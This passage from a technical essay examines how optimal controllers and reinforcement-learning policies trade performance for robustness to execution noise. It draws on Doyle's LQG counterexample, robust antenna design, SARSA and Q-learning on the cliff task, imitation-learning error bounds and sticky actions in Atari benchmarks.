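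In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) asked what margins remain once the filter is included. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His counterexample has two state variables:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

The controller measures only x₁, with sensor noise of intensity 1, and the disturbance w has intensity σ. The factor m is the strength of the actuator, and the filter predicts the state using m = 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on accuracy relative to effort. The optimal regulator multiplies both state estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the measurement error.

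Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)df is positive, or

m < 1 + 1/(df).

| q and σ | Excess actuator strength that guarantees instability |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.0096% |

An error in m affects stability through the product of the two gains, so the more strongly the controller reacts, the less error it can tolerate. For any particular q and σ, a small enough error is harmless, but no level of accuracy is enough for every LQG problem, because a designer can always choose a larger q or σ. Doyle also noted that engineers often regarded increasing q or σ as a way to make a design less sensitive.

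A reinforcement learner that gets close to the optimum can inherit this fragility. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) converted Doyle's system to time steps of 0.1 seconds, with q and σ both at 1,000. The optimal controller was stable only for actuator strengths between 0.9802 and 1.0007, and its phase margin was 0.07 degrees. They then searched for a four-parameter policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they computed the expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. The best policy performed about 8% worse than the optimum and was stable for strengths between 0.9633 and 1.0109.

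This policy tolerates about 1% excess actuator strength, about 16 times as much as the optimal one. The search didn't optimize for robustness, so one that did might find a policy that tolerates more for the same 8%. The comparison is still enough to establish a conflict, because if the actuator is 0.5% too strong, the optimal controller is unstable and its cost grows without limit, while the slightly worse policy still works.

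Doyle's example is somewhat special because one disturbance pushes both state variables at once. If the designer builds the filter as if a very large disturbance entered through the actuator alone, the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, but the margins come close to those of full observation. Doyle himself suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter design, and Venkataraman and Seiler restored some of the margin by adding noise during training. Doyle also noted that margins can become arbitrarily small even for systems that are stable without a controller, so the plant's instability is not the cause. He concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG controller.

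### The forty-ring antenna

This kind of fragility can occur without feedback. In an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, an antenna consists of forty concentric rings, and an amplifier multiplies the signal from each ring by a weight that the designer chooses once and never adjusts. The antenna's response to a wave from a given direction is the weighted sum of the forty ring responses. It should lie between 0.9 and 1 for directions between 77° and 90°, and be as close to zero as possible below 70°. The largest response below 70° is the sidelobe level.

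With exact weights, the optimal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski disturbed each weight by an independent random error of up to 0.1% and repeated this 100 times. The sidelobe level ranged from 97 to 536, and the response in the wanted directions, which should have been about 1, was off by as much as 1,338. They remark that the optimal design is meaningless in practice.

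The likely cause is cancellation. For errors of 0.1% to change the sum by hundreds, the individual terms must be on the order of 100,000 or more. The original problem doesn't penalise large weights, so the nominal optimum can have huge positive and negative terms that almost cancel, and a small relative error in any of them changes the sum a lot.

The robust design adds a safety margin to each requirement, proportional to the random variation that the errors would cause in the response. Large weights now make the requirements harder to meet.

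| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust to random errors | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust to the worst case | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The first robust design loses 0.047 in performance and gains at least 97 when errors are 0.1%. The worst-case design assumes that all forty errors could combine in the most harmful way. It has a considerably higher sidelobe level but offers little extra protection against random errors.

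The damage to the nominal design grows roughly in proportion to the size of the errors, so we estimate that the first robust design starts to outperform it at an error between one part in eleven million and one part in two million. Rounding the nominal weights to four significant digits would therefore be more than enough to ruin the antenna.

Part of the effect comes from judging the antenna by its worst direction. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an antenna to minimise the root-mean-square distance from an ideal response. Errors of 0.1% raised that distance from 0.014 to between 0.17 and 0.89, which is bad but far less extreme than the result under the worst-direction measure. The robust version's distance stayed at about 0.025 with or without errors.

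In other problems, solutions can be made robust with little loss of optimality. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined 90 linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, from the public NETLIB library. When they changed the uncertain coefficients by 0.01%, the standard solutions to 13 of the problems broke some constraint by more than 50%. Yet solutions that could withstand changes of 0.1% were never more than 1% worse on the objective. The uncertainty here is in the data, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that proportional errors in carrying out a solution have the same effect as a certain kind of error in the data.

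They found a similar pattern in a truss, a frame of thin bars designed to be as stiff as possible under one load. By their measure of flexibility, a stray load with 1% of the intended force could bend the optimal truss 17 times as much as the intended load did. A robust truss was only 0.2% more flexible than the optimal one under the intended load. We can therefore infer little from an optimum's extreme fragility about how much performance we would lose by choosing a more robust solution. If many solutions are almost as good as the optimum, some of them may be far more robust.

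### Tracing the whole frontier

A designer who doesn't know how much weight to give robustness may want to see all the reasonable compromises. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to compute them when the uncertainty is in the rewards. Each policy has a nominal performance P and a robustness R, which is its expected reward if the rewards turn out as badly as they can within known limits. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, Xu and Mannor look for the policy that maximises

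λP + (1 − λ)R.

Every policy on the frontier maximises this sum for some λ, and every policy that maximises it for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is on the frontier. The first claim holds because the agent can randomise. By choosing between two policies at random at the start, it can get any weighted average of their nominal values and at least the same average of their robustness. If it could only choose from a fixed list, the frontier might include a compromise that falls below the line between two other policies, and that compromise would not maximise the sum for any λ.

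Xu and Mannor use linear programming to find the policies. In the discounted case, they describe a policy by the numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, which is a linear constraint on x. The expected return, the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a), is also linear in x. The worst-case rewards add an inner minimisation, which a standard technique called duality turns into more linear constraints and variables.

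Only the objective now depends on λ. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. As λ changes, one corner stays optimal until a neighbouring corner becomes optimal instead, and the algorithm moves there in one step. Repeating this from λ = 0 to λ = 1 takes finitely many steps and yields the whole frontier. The number of steps can grow exponentially in theory, although Xu and Mannor say the method works well in practice.

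One application is a machine that wears out. At each stage, the owner either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it and risks more wear. Both the running cost and the uncertainty about it rise with wear. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, has a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy at the other end of the frontier has a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60 and raises the nominal cost by 1.97, or about 12%.

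This conflict exists only because the owner cares more about bad outcomes than about the average outcome. The running costs vary evenly around their nominal values, so each policy's average cost equals its nominal cost. An owner who wants the lowest average cost should therefore ignore the noise. Xu and Mannor confirmed this by drawing the costs at random 300 times for each policy. The nominal policy did well on the average, and the robust policies did better only on measures that heavily penalise large costs.

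Execution noise is harder to handle than reward noise because it changes where the agent goes. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the best compromise between nominal and worst-case performance may depend on how the agent reached its present state. In Xu and Mannor's example, the agent reaches a state where it can take a guaranteed 5 or a gamble that pays 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. On one route, the agent reaches this state under both models. With equal weights, the gamble scores 8 + 4 = 12 and the guaranteed option 5 + 5 = 10, so the agent should gamble. On the other route, the agent reaches this state only under the worst-case model. Its choice there affects only the worst-case part of the score, so it should take the guaranteed 5 over the gamble's 4.

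The same thing can happen with a compromise between J0 and Je. We can read λJ0 + (1 − λ)Je as the expected return of an agent that assigns probability λ to its execution being exact. If the agent reaches a state that only a slip could have led to, it knows that its execution isn't exact and should act accordingly. A policy that depends only on the present state cannot use this information. A policy that also depends on the past can, but there are far more such policies to consider, and Xu and Mannor conclude that the general problem is intractable.

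### What makes the price high in linear control

Solving a problem's whole frontier does not explain why tolerating noise requires giving up more performance in some problems than in others. Lee and colleagues derived bounds that explain this for the linear-quadratic regulator. They add an adversary that pushes the state at every step, on top of the random noise, and look for the best controller against both. They limit the adversary by subtracting κ² times the square of each push from its objective (they write γ for κ), so a larger κ means a weaker adversary. The bounds describe how much worse this robust controller performs than the optimal one when there is no adversary.

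For a given system and large enough κ, the upper and lower bounds on this extra cost both shrink in proportion to 1/κ⁴. The robust controller's matrix differs from the optimal one by an amount proportional to 1/κ², and the extra nominal cost is proportional to the square of that difference, as in other smooth problems. Doubling κ therefore cuts the extra cost by a factor of about 16.

The upper bound is larger for systems with poor controllability, in which commands have little influence on part of the state. The lower bound is larger when disturbances easily move the system while the optimal controller is running. To illustrate the first effect, Lee and colleagues simulated a system with two state variables in which the command affects only the second, and the second affects the first with strength ρ. As they raised ρ from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the optimal and robust controllers steadily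 narrowed. The bounds contain large factors and unspecified constants, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting the size of the tradeoff in a particular system.

A robust controller can sacrifice little performance even in a fairly realistic case. Lee and colleagues tested four controllers on a simplified model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed. With purely random disturbances, the ordinary optimal controller did best, but the robust one was comparable. When the average disturbance drifted slowly over time, the robust controller performed best, although none of the four had been designed for that pattern.

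These results assume that the controller observes the whole state. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derived similar bounds for estimating a state from noisy measurements. In these bounds, poor observability (some part of the state has little effect on what the sensors measure) takes the place of poor controllability. They have no such bounds for controllers that must both estimate the state and act on it, as in Doyle's problem. In their simulations of that case, the conflict was more severe when controllability and observability were both poor than when only one was.

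## Does the conflict vanish if the noise is counted in the objective?

A sceptic could reply that these examples compare a real score with an imaginary one. The agent crossing the field sometimes slips, so the only value it can get is its value under noise, Je. With a 5% chance of a slip at each step, the short path is worth −27.6 and the long path −9. The short path would be worth its nominal −5 only to an agent that never slips, and no such agent exists. On this view, the policy that maximises Je is the optimal policy, and the nominal value given up for robustness was never available.

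Je is the expected return of the behaviour a policy produces under noise, so maximising Je means finding the best behaviour that the noisy agent can produce. The short path looks better only if the comparison includes taking five steps beside the drop with no chance of a slip, which the agent cannot do.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, developed a careful form of this view for agents that need time to think. They define a perfectly rational agent as one whose response to everything it has observed gives the highest possible expected utility. But a real agent is a program running on a machine, and many ideal responses are beyond any program that the machine can run. They therefore compare programs instead of responses. For a machine M and a set of environments E with known probabilities, a bounded-optimal agent runs the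 program l that maximises

V(l, M, E),

which is the expected utility when M runs l. The maximum is over all programs that M can run.

One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is tournament chess. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. They claim that no program can play perfectly rational chess under these rules. But a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected result, and that program is bounded-optimal.

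Another of their examples shows how a random limit can change the ranking. A program has three rules for choosing an action:

- one takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2
- one takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.5
- one takes 7 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.7

With unlimited time, the 7-second rule is best. But suppose a deadline falls at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unfinished rule is worth nothing. The 7-second rule then has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.21. The 5-second rule has an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three rules does better.

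Russell and Subramanian's machines run out of time but make no errors. Their definition also works for execution noise if M is a machine that sometimes carries out the wrong action. V then equals Je. The designer can still choose the short path, but its score now includes the falls.

### Q-learning and SARSA on the cliff

The two learning algorithms from the cliff-walking exercise differ in exactly this respect. After each step, Q-learning changes its estimate of the value of action a in state s by the rule

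Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

and SARSA uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. In SARSA's rule, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In Sutton and Barto's version of the task, each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both algorithms take a random action 10% of the time. One of the four directions leads off the cliff, so an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of a random fall at each step.

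A fall loses the agent slightly more than 100 points, counting the lost progress. SARSA's estimates include this penalty whenever the next action is a step off the cliff, which lowers the value of each cell on the edge by roughly 2.5 points. The cliff is usually ten cells long, so walking beside it loses about 25 points to falls on average, while a path one row higher adds only two steps. SARSA therefore learns a path further up the grid. Q-learning uses the maximum value over next actions, which leaves out the random falls, so it learns the edge path, which is best for an agent that never acts at random. Q-learning also collects less reward than SARSA during learning.

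The higher path is worth its two extra steps only if the agent takes random actions more than about 0.75% of the time. If the designer gradually reduces the randomness, SARSA should eventually switch to the edge. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (2000), Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proved that SARSA converges to an optimal policy. The main conditions are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its choices become greedy in the limit. One suitable schedule sets the chance of a random action to c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1.

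The guarantee is weaker if the randomness never decreases. Singh and colleagues claim that a class of methods with constant exploration converges, but only to policies that are optimal "in a special sense". *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) still cites Singh and colleagues' theorem for decaying exploration as the best known result for SARSA with a table of values.

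Counting the noise in the objective doesn't always matter much. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 when the agent never explores. When half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the second action is better, but only by 58.8 to 58.6.

### Planning for a known error rate

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, go further than SARSA by turning the noisy problem into an ordinary one. Suppose that with probability e the agent's action comes from a fixed policy ρ, such as a uniformly random choice, instead of its own policy. They define a new Markov decision process whose reward for action a is (1 − e) times the original reward plus e times the average reward under ρ. They mix the transition probabilities in the same way. Any policy's value in the new problem equals its Je in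 the original, so πe is the new problem's optimal policy.

One way to learn it is to replace Q-learning's target with

r + γ[(1 − e) max Q(s′, a′) + e Σ ρ(a′ | s′)Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum is over all actions a′. With e = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. Shani and colleagues proved that the method converges at a fixed e, given standard conditions on the learning rate and enough visits to every action. They note that John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, had already proposed it.

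This rule requires the agent to know e and to record the action that actually occurred. Shani and colleagues also tried crediting the result to the action the agent chose and treating slips as part of the environment. The simplest version needs no estimate of e, which could suit a robot that doesn't detect its own errors. They could not prove that this version converges, because an agent that keeps choosing the same action may never learn enough about the others.

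Their theory also limits the price of robustness for this kind of noise. Let L be the largest expected loss, over all states, from letting ρ choose one action and then acting optimally. Shani and colleagues show that

J0(π0) − Je(πe) ≤ eL/(1 − γ).

They also show that πe does at least as well when the noise falls, so J0(πe) is at least Je(πe). The performance gap, J0(π0) − J0(πe), therefore cannot exceed eL/(1 − γ) either. With e = 1% and γ = 0.99, this limit equals L, the loss from a single random action in the most dangerous state. The gap is therefore small if the agent can recover from any random action with little loss, but the limit is of little use if one mistake can be catastrophic.

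A learned policy loses more because its value estimates contain errors. Errors of at most δ add at most 2(1 − e)γδ/(1 − γ) to the loss. This bound shrinks as e grows, because the agent's own choices then determine less of what it does.

Shani and colleagues tested the idea on five Atari video games, with 1% random actions in training and 0.1% in the test. In Riverraid, the agent that credited its chosen actions scored 12,846 in the test, compared with 9,049 for a standard deep Q-learning agent. In Breakout it scored slightly less, 392 against 402. On six simulated robot tasks, training that allowed for the noise mostly improved performance, even in tests without noise. As with Tessler and colleagues' agents, this is probably because agents that avoid disasters during training see more of the task and so learn better.

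### When the noise level is unknown

So far the designer has known e, the chance of a slip. Suppose instead that e is 0.2% with probability 0.8 and 5% with probability 0.2.

| Chance of a slip at each step | Probability | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 | −6.0 | −9.0 |
| 5% | 0.2 | −27.6 | −9.0 |
| Average | | −10.3 | −9.0 |

A designer who optimises for the most likely noise level would choose the short path, even though the long path is better on average. The long path is better on average whenever the higher noise level has a probability above about 14%.

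This is still compatible with the sceptic's argument, because the average over noise levels is a single objective. Russell and Subramanian's V already averages over environments. But someone has to supply the probabilities. Das, a computer scientist who supports bounded optimality as a goal for agent design, points out that it isn't obvious how to choose the set of problems an agent should expect. He adds that finding the best program is usually intractable even after the designer has chosen that set.

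Even with correct probabilities, an agent that doesn't know the noise level before each trip can average no better than −9, because it must use the same path at both noise levels. If it knew the level, it would take the short path at 0.2% and the long path at 5%, and would average −6.6. The agent can recover this difference of 2.4 points per trip by measuring the noise, but not through a change to the objective.

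An agent that makes several trips could also learn from its own falls, provided the noise level stays the same. On the short path, it would pay the fee about once in 100 trips at the lower level and once in 4.4 trips at the higher level. One simple strategy is to take the short path until the first fee and the long path from then on. If the agent has six or more trips to make, this beats always taking the long path. If wear or weather changes the noise level between trips, earlier falls are less informative.

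### When training and use differ

The noise in training often differs from the noise in use, because designers add random exploration during training and then reduce it or switch it off. An agent that learned the higher path on the cliff under 10% randomness will keep taking an unnecessary detour after the randomness stops, unless it continues to learn. If the agent learned the edge path instead, it will fall if its motors are unreliable in use.

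In the two-path example, it is safer to overestimate the noise. Preparing for 5% when the true rate is 0.2% loses 3 points per trip, while the opposite mistake loses 18.6. But overestimates can also reduce performance substantially. Shani and colleagues built a cliff-walking maze in which the agent had to cross a narrow passage to reach the goal. With 30% random actions everywhere, the best policy was to stay on the near side and never try for the goal. When they reduced the rate to 10% in the passage and the two states around it, the agents that allowed for the noise performed better, but ordinary Q-learning did not.

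A policy that suits a high noise level can perform worse when the noise falls. Shani and colleagues proved that this can happen when the noise is a bell-shaped error added to the action, as opposed to noise that replaces the action. For example, suppose a player throws darts at two very narrow targets 10 cm apart, with a sideways error whose standard deviation is 6 cm. The best place to aim is halfway between the targets, because the error may carry the dart to either one. If the player's hand becomes perfectly steady but the aim doesn't change, every dart misses. An engineer who improves the hardware may therefore also need to retrain the agent.

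The objective must also reflect the pattern of the errors, such as whether slips occur independently or all on the same wet day.

### Average return and rare disasters

Je is an average, and an agent's owner may care about more than the average. With a 0.5% chance of a slip at each step, the short path averages −7.5, better than the long path's −9, but about 2.5% of trips on the short path end in the fee of 100. An owner who could not afford that fee would reasonably choose the long path, even with perfect knowledge of the noise.

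The designer can include this preference in the objective as well. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) uses the target

r + γ[(1 − κ) Σ π(a′ | s′)Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′)],

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst next action. An agent that expected its next action to be the worst possible one with probability κ would use the same target. Mathematically, caution therefore works like an extra source of noise. But no test of a motor can determine the right κ if it represents how much average return the owner would give up to avoid disasters. Training against a worst-case opponent raises the same question of how much caution is appropriate.

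### Which part of the conflict remains

If the designer knows the noise, the noise stays the same in use, and only average return matters, the conflict is a modelling mistake. Choosing by Je then gives the agent the highest average return possible under that noise, which is more than it would get if the designer chose by J0.

J0 is still useful for deciding how much to spend on better hardware. At a slip rate of 5%, eliminating slips would improve the result from −9 to −5 for an agent that chooses its path well, a gain of 4 points per trip. For an agent that always takes the short path, the gain would be 22.6 points. A designer who measures the damage only on the second agent will therefore overestimate the value of better hardware.

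The conflict remains when one policy has to work at several noise levels and the agent cannot tell which level it faces. Measuring the noise better, or learning during use, can reduce the resulting loss in performance. Neither determines how much average return is worth giving up to prevent a rare disaster.

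## How much does a small execution error cost a trained policy?

A trained policy's loss from noise, J0(π) − Je(π), is fairly easy to estimate because it involves only a policy the designer already has. It also limits how serious the conflict can be. When the noise replaces actions, the price of robustness and the gain from robustness together can't exceed the optimal policy's loss, because they are two of its three parts and the third is never negative. Sensitivity analysis studies how the loss from noise depends on the size and kind of the errors.

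### When another action replaces the intended one

Suppose a policy π prescribes one action in each state, and with probability e a substitute action b replaces it. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent makes no further errors. Let Q(s, b) be the expected return if the agent takes b now and makes no errors afterwards. The difference V(s) − Q(s, b), the disadvantage of b, is the total expected return lost to one error, including any lost while the agent recovers.

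To get from one slip to many, we can follow the noisy agent and keep track of V. When it takes the prescribed action, the reward plus γ times the next state's V equals V(s) on average, so nothing is lost. When b replaces the action, the same sum equals Q(s, b) on average, which falls short of V(s) by the disadvantage. Now multiply the shortfall at each step t by γ^t and add them all up. Every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is V at the start minus the noisy agent's expected return. Therefore

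J0(π) − Je(π) = e/(1 − γ) × average disadvantage of the substitute action.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all the steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and the average gives more weight to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1%, an average disadvantage of 5 points causes a loss of 0.5 points. Shani and colleagues' limit has the same form but uses the most dangerous state instead of the average one.

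The formula is exact at every error rate if the average is over the states the noisy agent visits. It is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) contains a short proof and credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford.

An engineer who estimates the loss only from error-free runs can average over the wrong states. On the short path beside the drop, five steps, each with a 5% chance of a 100-point penalty, give an estimated loss of 25. The true loss is 22.6, because an agent that has already incurred the penalty loses nothing from a second slip. The estimate can also be too low. If an agent walks one row back from the edge, it loses only the step back after its first slip, but a second slip in the same direction sends it over. Error-free runs never reach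 the edge, so an estimate based on them leaves out these falls.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on this kind of mistake. They wanted to know how much a policy improves when the agent sometimes follows a better one, but the same algebra covers a worse one. Let A be the average disadvantage over the states in error-free runs, and M the largest expected disadvantage, in absolute size, in any state. The loss is then at most

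e/(1 − γ) × [A + 2eγM/(1 − γ(1 − e))].

With γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is about 2% of M at e = 0.01% and almost as large as M at e = 1%. Error-free runs are therefore a reliable guide only when e is much smaller than 1 − γ, so that a second error is unlikely while the first still matters.

### Small errors in a continuous action

A motor rarely replaces one command with a completely different one. More often it adds a small error ξ to the intended action a. If Q is smooth, then

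Q(s, a + ξ) ≈ Q(s, a) + Q′ξ + ½Q″ξ²,

where Q′ and Q″ are the slope and the second derivative of Q with respect to the action. For Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ², the average of ξ is 0 and the average of ξ² is σ². The slope term disappears, and the average loss from one noisy action is about ½σ²c, where c = −Q″ is the curvature of Q at the intended action. With several action variables, c is the sum of their curvatures.

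For example, if Q falls by 3 points times the square of the error, the curvature is 6. Noise with σ = 0.1 then causes a loss of 0.03 points per step, or 3 points in total with γ = 0.99. Halving σ cuts the loss to a quarter.

This approximation fails if the noise can carry the action past a sudden drop in Q. Suppose the best steering command is 0 and an error of ξ reduces Q by ξ², but any error above 0.3 takes the vehicle off a ledge and reduces Q by another 100. The approximation misses this drop because the curvature of Q at 0 is the same with or without the ledge.

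| Standard deviation of the noise | Loss estimated from curvature | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.145 |
| 0.15 | 0.023 | 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 6.7 |

Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the loss by almost 60, whereas the curvature formula would predict a factor of 4. A test at the lower noise level would not reveal this increase.

Execution noise does more harm when the best action lies exactly at a limit, as it often does in constrained problems. For example, suppose a machine earns a points by running at speed a, but loses 100 points if its speed exceeds 1. With perfect execution, the best speed is 1. Any symmetrical noise, however small, pushes the speed over the limit half the time, so the expected loss is about 50 points. With σ = 0.01, a target speed of 0.96 reduces the chance of crossing the limit to about 1 in 30,000. This target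 lowers the score under perfect execution by 0.04 points but raises the expected score under noise by almost 50.

If the penalty for crossing the limit grows gradually from zero, the loss is proportional to the noise level σ, so halving the noise only halves the loss.

### Errors that grow and errors that die out

The effect of an error depends partly on whether the deviation it causes grows or shrinks over later steps. If a vehicle is 0.01 metres off course and the deviation grows by 10% per step, it reaches 0.01 × 1.1^50, or about 1.17 metres, after 50 steps. If it shrinks by 10% per step, only about 0.05 millimetres remain. New errors also occur at every step. If each adds 0.01 metres in the same direction, the total never exceeds 0.1 metres when deviations shrink at that rate, but reaches 11.6 metres after 50 steps when they grow.

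The growth factor depends on both the policy and the system. If a vehicle's deviations grow by a factor of 1.1 without steering, a controller that removes 0.2 metres for each metre of deviation can reduce the factor to 0.9. A controller that reacts in the wrong direction can increase it.

Q already includes this growth. Suppose the penalty at each step is the square of the deviation, and γ = 0.99. If the deviation is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, one error of 0.01 adds about 0.0005 to the total penalty. If it is multiplied by 1.1, the squared deviation grows by 21% per step while discounting reduces it by only 1%, so the total grows without limit and the curvature formula does not apply. In practice, the growth stops when the vehicle leaves the road or hits something.

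### Learning from an expert

Researchers have studied accumulating errors most closely in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. If the designer wants the expert's policy, a learner that copies it with errors is executing it imperfectly, and much of the mathematics is the same as for implementation noise. Copying errors differ from implementation noise in that the learner carries out its own policy faithfully.

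Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. If each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic in T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and every later step may then cost 1, since the learner may be in states that the demonstrations never covered.

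Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that growth of this kind does occur in some problems. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not accumulate. It matches a process in which each slip makes all later answers wrong until another slip reverses the effect, much like two tit-for-tat players after an accidental defection.

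The bound is much lower if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, if ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. With u = 3 and the same T and ε, this bound is 0.3, compared with 10 for the quadratic bound. To reduce errors in the learner's own states, their method DAGGER lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in the states it reaches, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far.

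If a motor slips at the same rate everywhere, the relevant bound is uTε, with e in place of ε. After a slip, the agent still has the right policy for its new situation if its training covered that situation. The loss grows with the square of T only if one slip can spoil a large share of the remaining steps.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The quadratic bound depends on the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's. That works for choices such as words or chess moves, but a learner choosing a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so by this measure its error rate is close to 100% even if every angle is only slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, H.

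Their first result concerns systems that seem easy to control. The system is stable both without any control and with the expert in charge, in the sense that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. The expert's policy is smooth and has no randomness. The learner sees only n demonstrations, does not know the system's dynamics, and can't practise. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the present state, and any noise it adds must be the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which learners can copy the expert's demonstrated actions with an error of about εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. But for every learner of this kind, there is some problem in the family where the extra cost during execution is at least a constant times

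1.05^H × εₙ,

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. In a simple version, the state has two variables, and the demonstrations show how to respond to only the second, so the learner has to guess how strongly to respond to the first. In one example, each step multiplies any initial error in the first variable by 1.4 + a in one system and −0.9 + a in the other, where a is the learner's response. The first system's expert uses a = −1.4, which removes the error at once, but in the second system the same response multiplies it by −2.3. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which still lets the error grow by 15% per step in both systems.

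A learner that did nothing would be safe, since both systems are stable on their own, but it wouldn't be copying the expert. Copying the expert's response to the second variable removes an interaction that would otherwise damp the first.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a problem of this type, the networks performed worse during execution as training continued, even though their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands eventually did better than all the learned policies. This is an artificial worst case, but it shows that accuracy on expert demonstrations can be a poor measure of how a policy handles its own errors.

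If the system can be unstable without control, the growth factor rises to 2^H, again up to a ceiling, and no type of policy avoids it in the worst case. This result requires a state with enough variables, about 30 for a 20-step task.

Exponential growth is not inevitable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learned policy itself keeps the system stable, the extra cost is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

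times the total imitation error. Here ρ is the factor by which disturbances shrink at each step, C is a constant of at least 1, and L limits how sharply the policy reacts to a change in state. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is 30, however long the task is. A learner that knew the dynamics could consider only policies of this kind. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent exponential growth.

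Another remedy is action chunking, a common technique in robotics in which the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and carries it out without observing the state in between. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. They note that robots often meet this condition because the learned policy only chooses target positions, and a separate fast controller moves the arm to them. For less stable systems, they add noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, as the older method DART does.

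### Atari agents that memorised their moves

Ignoring the state for a few steps can help an agent, but ignoring it for a whole task makes the agent very fragile. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games that became a standard test for reinforcement learning. Originally, almost every game started in the same position and the same actions always had the same results, so an agent could get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses.

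Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, used an agent called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute stores the sequences of moves it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally moving at random to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions". At each frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Agents usually hold each action for four or five frames, which reduces the effect. An action held for four frames has a 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, chance of never taking effect.

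They trained and tested the Brute and a deep Q-network (DQN), which chooses actions from the screen image, both with and without sticky actions.

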